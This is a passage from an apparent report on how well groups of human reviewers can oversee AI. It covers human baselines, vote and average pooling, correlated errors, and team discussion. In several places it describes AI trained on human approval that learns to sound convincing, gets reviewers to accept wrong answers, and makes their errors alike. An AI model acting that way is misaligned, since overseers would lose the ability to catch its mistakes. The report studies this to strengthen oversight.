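The scores above don't settle this, but they suggest some limits. A panel with reference materials should score at least as high as the generalists, who got 36%. The upper limit is the 100% that the hospitals behind the cases score by definition, because the test counts the published diagnosis as correct. That overstates their ability, since the journal is unlikely to choose a case that nobody could solve. The hospitals also had real patients to examine and could wait for results.

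To match MAI-DxO, the panel would have to solve nearly three quarters of the cases that the generalists missed even with reference materials. That is a lot, but it may be possible, since a disease that a generalist sees once in a career may be routine for the right specialist. But nobody knows who the right specialist is until they have some idea of the diagnosis. A panel with many specialties would be more likely to include that person, and pooling several doctors' independent diagnoses can also help. The study shows that the AI outperforms generalists working under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that a hospital would be unable to check the AI's diagnoses.

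### More hours and more attempts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the effect of time in its 2024 benchmark RE-Bench. Human experts and AI agents worked on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours split across several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

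Testing only the two-hour condition would have suggested that the agents were superhuman, while testing only the longest would have suggested the opposite. Epoch AI cites research of this kind as a reason to think that the FrontierMath teams would have gained more from extra time than o4-mini would. But the agents tested at different time limits were from 2024, and the time limit at which people overtake AI, if there still is one, has surely changed.

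Counting the best of several attempts was more reasonable in RE-Bench than in the FrontierMath contest. RE-Bench participants could usually run the scoring program themselves, so a real team that made four attempts would know which one to keep.

The AI's budget matters too. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each for ten research problems in mathematics, and 30 expert reviewers graded the results. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, which an academic team built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. At least one system solved each problem, so the any-solver score for AI was 100%. A comparison between AI and a team of mathematicians could therefore use the $36 run, the $1,888 run or the best result from all five systems. For oversight, the natural choice is whichever setup produced the work that needs checking.

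Researchers can also report where the AI would rank among human competitors. About 400 teams took part in *AI vs. Humans*, a 2025 hacking contest with an AI track run by Palisade Research, and the best AI entrants finished in the top 5%. Unlike an average, a ranking shows that the AI beat most teams but perhaps not all of them. The rank still depends on who entered, since beating 95% of hobbyists is much easier than beating 95% of professionals.

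### What a baseline should report

Wei and colleagues published recommendations in 2025 for how to run and report human baselines. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, draw on them heavily in a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For a human baseline, the standard distinguishes between a minimum and what earns full credit:

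| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Scores | Summary statistics, such as the average | Uncertainty, and the reason for choosing that statistic |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | How the researchers motivated people, and the time they typically spent |

Reports should also disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI's, such as each person answering only the questions in their own field. Calling the participants "experts" isn't enough, because their expertise could have little to do with the task. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who warn that small samples make baselines noisy and advise calculating in advance how many people a study needs.

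Epoch AI's account of the FrontierMath contest includes nearly all of this, which is why readers can debate what the 19% means. Developers' own reports have been less complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

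A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as a score that a panel of specialists would find worrying or the score of an earlier AI model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with each other has a ratchet effect, in which each new model can look like a small step from the last while the absolute level of ability becomes dangerous.

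Careless baselines tend to be too low, because people who are rushed, badly paid or without their usual tools do worse than they could. McCaslin and colleagues note that this can make an AI seem riskier than it is. It can also make the AI seem harder to oversee. An any-solver score from forty specialists would make the AI seem easier to oversee than it is if the real overseer were one employee with a queue of outputs to approve.

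Wei and colleagues recommend time limits that resemble the conditions of the people who might misuse the AI. For oversight, the equivalent is to test people under the conditions in which they will review the AI's work. If a company gives its reviewers ten minutes per output and an AI assistant, the people in its baseline should get the same. The company should also give them AI work that contains known errors and measure the share they catch. Neither the FrontierMath contest nor the MAI-DxO study did this.

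## Pooling independent judgements: averages, votes and shared errors

*Pooling* means combining people's independent judgements by averaging or voting. It is the easiest way to benefit from having several overseers, because they never have to meet or persuade each other. A hospital could, for example, show a difficult case to nine doctors separately and count their diagnoses as votes. Whether nine doctors do much better than one depends on how good they are and how often they make the same mistakes.

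### Votes

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about votes in 1785. Suppose *n* judges each choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd so that there are no ties. The majority is right when more than half of the judges are, which happens with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

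where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

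Overseers can easily end up in this second situation. People who judge an AI's answers well overall may still be wrong more often than right about the answers that contain errors, especially if the AI has learned to sound convincing. In one version of Wen and colleagues' reading task, people accepted most of the model's wrong answers after its RLHF training, though not before. Suppose nine such readers had voted on each answer, with unrelated mistakes and with every wrong answer equally convincing:

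| | Wrong answers accepted by one reader | Wrong answers accepted by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 29% |
| After training | 65% | 83% |

Voting would have helped before the training and done harm after it, though in reality both effects would probably be smaller. If some wrong answers fooled nearly everyone and the rest fooled nobody, voting would change very little.

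Instead of requiring a majority, overseers could reject an answer whenever at least three of nine readers object. After the training, this rule would reject 66% of the wrong answers, compared with 35% for a single reader and 17% for a majority vote, but it would also reject more correct answers. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested majority voting and two threshold rules of this kind on mammograms, where radiologists decide whether to call a patient back for more tests. All three rules caught more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms.

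### Averages

Many judgements are numbers, such as a probability or a cost. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is *t*. Call their estimates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the average of the estimates *c*. Then

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *c*)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This follows from writing each person's error as (*x*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − *t*), squaring it, and averaging over everyone. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

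For example, suppose three people estimate the cost of a bridge that ends up costing $100 million. They guess 80, 110 and 125, so their average is 105. The squared errors of the guesses are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 350, leaves 25, which is the square of the average guess's error of 5. The average was closer than any single guess because some guesses were too low and others too high.

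If the guesses had been 110, 120 and 130, the average individual squared error would have been about 467 and the variance only about 67. The crowd's average of 120 would have missed by 20, twice the first person's error.

The identity is true for any set of numbers, whether or not people guessed independently. It guarantees that the squared error of the average guess is no larger than the average of the individual squared errors, though it may be larger than the best guesser's. It also doesn't mean that disagreement is good in itself. Adding someone who guesses at random increases the variance, but usually increases the average individual error by more.

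### When judges make the same mistakes

*Error correlation*, written *r*, is the degree to which different judges make the same mistakes. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose each judge's error has variance *s*² and each pair of judges has the same error correlation. The sum of *n* errors then has variance *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*², with one term for the judges and one for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

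*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. With *r* = 0.3, averaging ten judges reduces the variance to 0.37*s*², the same as averaging 2.7 independent judges. However many judges are added, their average can't be more precise than that of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent judges.

| Error correlation | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
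|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The calculation assumes that errors balance out over many questions. If all the judges are consistently too optimistic, their average will be too.

Voting has a similar limit. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on 80 ordinary questions and 20% of the time on 20 trick questions. Each judge gets 60 out of 100, as in Condorcet's example, and a majority of nine gets about 72, only slightly fewer than if all the questions had been equally hard. But a bigger crowd will never get much past 80, and voting makes the results on the trick questions much worse. A single judge gets four of them right on average, while a majority of nine will usually get none.

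An AI's remaining errors may well be trick questions in this sense, partly because experts share training. Doctors who studied from the same textbooks may overlook the same rare disease, and programmers who learned the same habits may write the same simple tests. Ten more students like those in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment would probably have found few extra bugs.

A persuasive AI can also raise *r* among people who would otherwise make unrelated mistakes. Nine reviewers who might each misread a contract differently are likely to misread it in the same way if they all read the same smooth but wrong summary first. Training on human approval could make this worse, because it rewards arguments that persuade many people over ones that persuade a few. If *r* rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as a result, ten reviewers would be worth fewer than two independent ones, down from about five. A test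 of the same reviewers on ordinary work wouldn't reveal the change.

### Pooled diagnoses

Medicine has some of the best evidence on pooling, because many doctors can judge the same case without talking to each other. *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments* (Kurvers et al., 2016) analysed more than 20,000 judgements by over 140 doctors looking for breast and skin cancer. Pooled judgements beat the best doctor in a group when its members were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed a lot. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same for X-rays of the lower spine. When one person is known to be much better than the others, relying on that person is often better than pooling.

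Those decisions had only two options, such as cancer or no cancer. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) studied open-ended diagnosis on an online platform where doctors and medical students solve teaching cases. It covered 1,572 cases and 2,069 users, most of them trainees. Each user gave a ranked list of diagnoses. To pool the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point each time a user ranked it first, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third, and so on. A diagnosis that three users ranked second would beat one that a single user ranked first. An individual or group counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three.

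| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| One user | 62.5% |
| Two users, pooled | 75.0% |
| Five users, pooled | 80.3% |
| Nine users, pooled | 85.6% |
| One specialist, on cases in their own specialty | 66.3% |
| Two non-specialists, pooled, on those cases | 77.7% |
| Nine non-specialists, pooled, on those cases | 85.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first few people. More surprisingly, two doctors from outside the relevant specialty did better than one specialist. But that comparison included only 54 specialists and 166 cases, and on these teaching cases the specialists were barely more accurate than other individuals. Their advantage might be much larger on rare diseases.

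The gain doesn't depend on allowing three guesses. When each user gave a single diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted, nine users still beat one by 19.7 percentage points.

Pooling can work better here than Condorcet's theorem suggests, because there are thousands of possible diagnoses. If four doctors out of nine name the right disease and the other five name five different wrong ones, the right disease wins with less than half the votes. But this only helps if the wrong answers are scattered. An overseer who shows nine doctors an AI's diagnosis and asks whether they agree turns an open question into a choice between two options and exposes all nine to the same possible error. It would be safer to ask for their own diagnoses before showing them the AI's.

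Pooling open-ended answers takes more work because someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. One of Barnett and colleagues' physicians judged every answer by hand. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises this approach as slow and open to disagreement, and automates the matching instead.

These results also suggest roughly how much pooling might have helped the generalists whom Microsoft compared with MAI-DxO. In Barnett and colleagues' study, pooling nine users' answers solved about 61% of the cases that an individual would have missed. The same proportional gain would raise the score of the generalists with reference materials from 36% to about 75%, still short of the AI's 83%. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because Microsoft's cases were much harder and pooling helps little when hardly anyone in the group knows the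 answer.

### Mixed groups of doctors and AI models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added AI models to such groups. They used 2,133 written cases from the same platform, 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A program matched each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary. It then scored the diagnoses much as Barnett and colleagues had, but also gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases.

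Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models pooled beat 85% of physicians. Even so, adding a single physician to any of the models improved its accuracy. Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

Physicians and models made different mistakes. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed, and pooled groups of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was less useful as a check than its accuracy would suggest.

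That is encouraging for oversight, because it means people can correct a system more accurate than they are. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them gained the least from human help. A 2026 model leaves fewer errors for physicians to correct, and physicians may also make the errors that remain. The platform's editors also chose cases for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

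The physicians' own mistakes were also far from independent. An individual physician left the correct diagnosis off the list in 49% of cases, and a pooled group of five did so in 22%. If the misses had been unrelated, all five physicians would have missed the diagnosis in only about 3% of cases. Some of the difference arises because a diagnosis that only one physician named can drop off the group's list, but much of it probably comes from cases that were hard for everyone.

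The physicians in the study never saw the models' answers, so the models' mistakes could not influence theirs. In a hospital, the doctor might read the AI's diagnosis first and be swayed by it. Zöller and colleagues mention an arrangement that avoids some of this influence. One doctor and the AI each make a diagnosis, and a second doctor steps in only if they disagree. This saves a lot of work, but nobody checks the diagnosis again when the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

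### Individuals, teams and crowds in forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of pooling because nobody knows the answer when people make their judgements, and everyone can see later who was right. A common measure is the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the score is a squared error, the crowd-error identity also applies to averaged forecasts.

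The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether a government would fall by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others to teams that could discuss the questions online. They also averaged the forecasts of people working alone and ran prediction markets, where participants bet on events and the price serves as a pooled probability.

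Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the main results in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. In the first year, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Pooling alone could explain much of that gap, so comparing teams with the averaged forecasts of people working alone is a better test of discussion. Ordinary teams beat those averages by about 10%, and prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. Each year the project also put roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called *superforecasters*, into their own teams, which beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

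Letting these forecasters talk to each other worked better than pooling independent forecasts. Talking probably made their errors more alike, but it also let them share information and correct mistakes, and in this setting the benefit outweighed the harm. Choosing good forecasters helped even more.

The project also found that it could improve averaged forecasts by moving them further from 50%. Suppose the evidence available to everyone makes an event 50% likely, and each of three people has a separate clue that raises this to 70%. Their average forecast is 70%, but someone who knew all three clues would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 together, giving about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three had instead got the same clue from one newspaper article, 70% would be right. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which an overseer will often have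 to guess.

### AI against pooled human forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for that median (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

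A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post objected that comparing one AI with a crowd's median forecast was unfair to the AI, because the median is usually more accurate than any particular member. If so, a system that equals the median is probably more accurate than the typical superforecaster. But Cassi's system pools forecasts from several models, so it isn't a single judge either.

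The human forecasts in the comparison have weaknesses too. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that they date from 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. ForecastBench therefore compares AI with pooled superforecasters, but not with the superforecaster teams that did best in the original project. The institute also has to extrapolate from the 2024 forecasts to newer questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time.

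The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more current human baseline. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, selected for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions put to its AI bots. The platform ranked each professional and bot individually. It also compared the professionals' pooled forecasts with those of ten leading bots, which it chose by their results on other questions. Wilson (2026) reported the next round on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

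| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who beat every bot | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ten pooled bots against ten pooled professionals | −1.25 | −0.26 |

A negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 means the bots gave the actual result about 1% less probability than the professionals did. Neither gap is statistically significant, whereas in the second quarter of 2025 the score had been −20.03, or about 18% less probability.

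In summer 2026, the best bot did better than six of the ten professionals, and the two pools were about equal. In spring, the professionals could see and comment on each other's forecasts, so even individually they weren't really lone experts. Without their colleagues' forecasts, fewer of them might have beaten the bots. They also had three days per question, while the bots had an hour and a half.

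Other evidence puts AI slightly further ahead. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament open to the public. He works with a company that makes such agents. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged in November that specialised AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

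An AI can also match a crowd's accuracy by copying the crowd. On ForecastBench's market questions, systems can see the current market price, which pools many people's judgement. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Good performance on these questions doesn't show that an AI could manage without human forecasts, and an overseer who compared its forecast with the market's would learn little if the two agreed.

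An AI that forecasts less accurately than a prediction market can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than prediction markets on a hard set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the markets' was more accurate than using the markets alone. Human forecasts could likewise remain useful after AI becomes more accurate than people, but only if people make their forecasts before seeing the AI's.

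### Small crowds of the best judges

If some judges are much better than others, an overseer can pool only the best. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and averaged the estimates of the top few. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, averaging everyone worked well in some settings and badly in others, as did relying on one expert. Averaging the top five was accurate across a much wider range of settings.

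The correlation formula helps explain why five judges can be enough. With *r* = 0.3, the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.44*s*², compared with 0.30*s*² for an unlimited crowd. If the five best judges each have an error variance a third lower than that of the crowd's members, their average has an error variance of about 0.29*s*², which is lower than a crowd of any size can achieve.

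The Metaculus bots show the same pattern. In spring, pools of two to ten of the best bots all did about equally well, and larger pools did worse. Wilson reports that in summer, a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the pool of ten. Errors shared between models also limit the gain from a larger pool, and research cited in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated.

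Select crowds can fail in the same way. If the five best judges are the best because they all learned one good method, their errors may have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Their average would then have a variance of 0.40*s*², which is higher than for the average of ten ordinary judges.

The method also needs a way to identify the best judges. Forecasters build a record as events unfold, but a person who reviews an AI's research plans may never find out which approvals were mistakes. An organisation can test its reviewers on work with known errors, but score differences on a short test are mostly luck. On a 20-item test, two reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will differ by about 12 percentage points on average. Reviewers who are good at finding errors that colleagues planted also may not be good at finding those that a persuasive AI leaves.

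### When the minority is right

Sometimes most people are wrong and a few know better, but there is no track record to show who those few are. In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people what they think the answer is and what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

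The paper's best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 80% of people will agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg but realise that most people don't, so they predict that 90% will say yes. The average prediction is then about 84% for yes and 16% for no. "No" gets 35%, more than twice its predicted share, so the method picks it. In the paper's tests, which included state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

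The method works because people who know the answer can often see why others would get it wrong, while people who are wrong rarely suspect that they have missed something. Reviewing AI work could fit this pattern well. Someone who finds a subtle flaw in a convincing proof will probably expect most colleagues to miss it, so even a few objections could be more than the group predicted.

Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, can't help if nobody finds the flaw, or if those who find it assume that everyone else will too. It can also overturn a correct majority. If 90% of people give the right answer but the group expected 95%, the wrong answer wins because it got 10% of the votes instead of the expected 5%. Small groups make this more likely. In a panel of nine who expect 5% of reviewers to object, one careless objection makes up 11% of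 the votes, which is enough to reject good work.

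## Discussion in teams: when a group beats its best member

Voting and averaging give a reviewer who has found a flaw no chance to explain it. If one of nine reviewers notices that a proof divides by zero, the vote is still eight to one in the proof's favour. In a discussion, that reviewer can point to the line, and the other eight will probably change their minds. But they could also talk the reviewer out of a correct objection that is harder to demonstrate, or spend the whole meeting on something else.

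In the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 model of group productivity, a group's actual performance is the potential its members' abilities give it, minus its *process loss*. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) lists several explanations for this loss from earlier research. People may try less hard when others are present, they may compete with each other, or they may fall into groupthink, where the wish to agree crowds out criticism.

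Process loss also depends on how many members must have the right answer before the others accept it. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others:

| Members who must have the answer before the group adopts it | Chance that the group gets it right |
|---|---|
| One | 76% |
| Two | 35% |
| Three | 8% |

The group's any-solver score of 76% assumes that one member who solves the problem can convince the rest. If it takes two such members, the score falls by more than half, to only slightly above that of one person working alone. If it takes three, the group would do better to use the answer of a member picked at random.

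### When members can recognise the right answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished *intellective* tasks, where people can show that an answer is correct, from *judgmental* tasks, where they can't. Arithmetic is intellective, while choosing the best candidate for a job is judgmental. A task is intellective for a group only if someone has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the correct answer, and the others know enough to follow. If only one reviewer understands a proof, checking it is effectively a judgmental task for the rest of the panel.

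In 2006 Laughlin and three colleagues tested groups on a letters-to-numbers problem, an intellective task in which each letter from A to J stands for a different digit from 0 to 9. In each round, solvers propose a sum in letters, receive the answer in letters, and then guess what a letter stands for and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few rounds as possible. A good opening move is to add all ten letters. The digits add up to 45, so the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5. Almost anyone can see why this works, even though many people wouldn't think of it.

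The researchers compared each group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. This standard is much harder to beat than the average individual, and fairer because both sides use the same number of people. Groups of three, four and five all beat the best individuals, according to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that the groups also used more sophisticated equations, and that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006) found in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* that, on similar puzzles, groups of three outperformed both pairs and the best of three individuals.

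A group can beat its best member on these problems because each problem takes many steps, and a different person may have the best idea at each step. One member suggests adding all the letters, another sees what the result rules out, and a third catches a slip. Laughlin credited the groups' success to their ability to adopt correct answers, reject wrong ones and process information effectively. The 30% example above leaves out this combining of ideas because it treats a problem as something each person either solves or doesn't.

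Even on intellective tasks, groups don't always beat their best members. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and sets of four people working separately tried to infer a rule from evidence. The groups were about as good as the second-best individuals at finding correct rules, as one would expect if a good idea usually needed a second supporter. They were as good as the best individuals at rejecting implausible rules. The second result is more relevant to oversight because much of an overseer's job is to reject errors. Matching the best of four people is useful because organisations often don't know in advance which reviewer is best.

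### When each member knows something different

Discussion should be especially valuable when members hold different parts of the evidence, but *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) found that groups often fail to combine it.

They asked groups of four students to choose among three hypothetical candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and four negative ones. Candidates B and C each had four of both. The remaining attributes in each profile were neutral. Some groups received all of this information. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the positive ones, and each member read a different two. In one version, each member also read all four of B's positive attributes but only one of the four negative ones, again a different one for each person. Together, the members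 still had enough information to see that A was the strongest candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*.

When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups chose A, but only 18% did when the information was divided among members, even though the researchers had warned participants that others might know things they didn't. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of individuals before discussion to 75% afterwards. People also became more likely to remember the winner's good points, most of which everyone had known from the start.

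Part of the explanation is that a fact known to four people has four chances of coming up, while a fact known to one person has only one. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 30%. The group will then hear about 76% of the facts that everyone knows and 30% of those that only one member knows. In the version that favoured B, the discussion would on average include:

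| | Positive points mentioned | Negative points mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2.4 of 8 | 3.0 of 4 |
| Candidate B | 3.0 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 |

B comes out ahead even though nobody in this calculation argues for a favourite or withholds information. Stasser and Titus think real discussions are worse, because people also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much to remember.

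Seven groups chose A despite having divided information, and all seven included at least two members who preferred A before the discussion. One supporter was apparently not enough. Splitting the opposition between B and C didn't help either, although the researchers had expected disagreement to bring out more information.

Part of the problem may have been that nobody could prove A was the best candidate. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery with the clues divided among them. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case found the culprit more often than groups that believed they could only make a judgement. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included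 people who knew each other did better when the clues were divided.

A company deciding whether to release an AI model could easily face a hidden profile. Suppose four evaluation teams all know that the model did well on the standard tests, and each has also seen one strange incident that looks harmless by itself. When the teams meet, they will tend to dwell on the test scores and may never discuss the four incidents together. The company could reduce this risk by circulating a written list of incidents before anyone says whether they favour release.

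### Pairs of equal and unequal skill

Bahrami and colleagues studied judgements that neither member of a pair could prove. Two people watched two displays, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person decided which display it was in, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

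The researchers measured each person's *sensitivity*, *s*, by how steeply their answers changed with the contrast difference. Someone with high sensitivity can reliably detect a small difference. They then tested four models of what the members of a pair might learn from each other:

| What the pair can use | Predicted sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Only their two choices, with a coin flip if they disagree | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 |
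| Their choices, plus feedback that shows who is usually right | The larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ |
| Each person's confidence | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 |
| What each person saw and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) |

The confidence formula fitted the results best. To derive it, suppose that a contrast difference of *d* gives each person an impression equal to *d* plus random noise. The impression is positive if it favours the second display and negative if it favours the first. A person's sensitivity, *s*, is 1 divided by the standard deviation of their noise. Their confidence is their impression divided by that same standard deviation, so it averages *s* × *d* and has a variance of 1. If the pair adds the two confidences and goes with the sign of the total, the total averages (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × *d*. Its variance is 2 if the errors are unrelated, so its standard deviation is √2. The pair's sensitivity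 is therefore (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

The pair beats its better member only if (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 is greater than *s*₁, where *s*₁ is the larger sensitivity. This requires *s*₂ to be more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of *s*₁. For example, take a contrast difference at which the stronger member is right 84% of the time:

| Weaker member's sensitivity, as a share of the stronger's | Weaker member alone | Pair |
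|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% right | 92% right |
| 60% | 73% | 87% |
| 41% | 66% | 84% |
| 20% | 58% | 80% |
| 0% | 50% | 76% |

The weaker member can make the pair's decisions worse even when both people report their confidence honestly, because the pair gives equal weight to equal confidence although the stronger member's confidence is better evidence. Under the fourth model, the pair would also know how reliable each person was and could discount the weaker one accordingly, so a second opinion would never make the decisions worse.

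In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivities outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to some people's displays. When this left one person with less than about 40% of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better member. In a third experiment, participants could see each other's choices but not discuss them, and the advantage over the better member disappeared.

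In the last experiment, discussion helped even though pairs never found out whether they were right. This is encouraging, since people who oversee AI often don't find out either. But confidence is probably a better guide to what someone saw than to whether a polished argument is sound. If an AI has learned to sound convincing, reviewers may be most confident where it has hidden its errors best. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which discussion increased errors more for overconfident pairs than for others.

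People may not need to talk to get the benefit. *Does interaction matter?* describes research in which always taking the more confident of two people's separate answers could also beat the better person. An organisation could collect confidence ratings along with its reviewers' verdicts, use the more confident verdict in some cases, and hold meetings only for the others.

Bahrami and colleagues tested only pairs, but the same derivation gives a sensitivity of (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/√*n* for a group of *n*. Suppose an expert works with *n* − 1 novices who are all equally skilled. The group beats the expert alone only if each novice has more than 1/(√*n* + 1) of the expert's sensitivity. The threshold is 41% with one novice, 33% with three and 25% with eight. So adding several weak reviewers can improve on an expert's judgment even when adding just one would make it worse. This assumes that the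 novices' errors are unrelated, which they often won't be.

The formula also suggests that adding a newcomer to a group of four equals helps only if the newcomer has at least 47% of each member's sensitivity. For very large groups, the requirement approaches 50%. An organisation that knows its reviewers' records can do better than leaving people out, either by giving the stronger reviewers more weight or by letting the expert decide after hearing what the others noticed.

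### Are some teams better at everything?

If some teams work well together whatever the task, an organisation could test for this ability and choose overseers who have it. Anita Woolley and four colleagues reported evidence of such an ability in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles, planning a shopping trip and typing a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which they called *c*, accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance, according to Blanchard and colleagues' review.

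The factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15). Groups scored higher on it when their members were good at reading emotions and took equal turns speaking. Groups with more women also scored higher, which the researchers attributed to women's better average performance at reading emotions. A group's score predicted how well it would play checkers against a computer (0.52) and, less strongly, how well it would do on an architectural design task (0.28).

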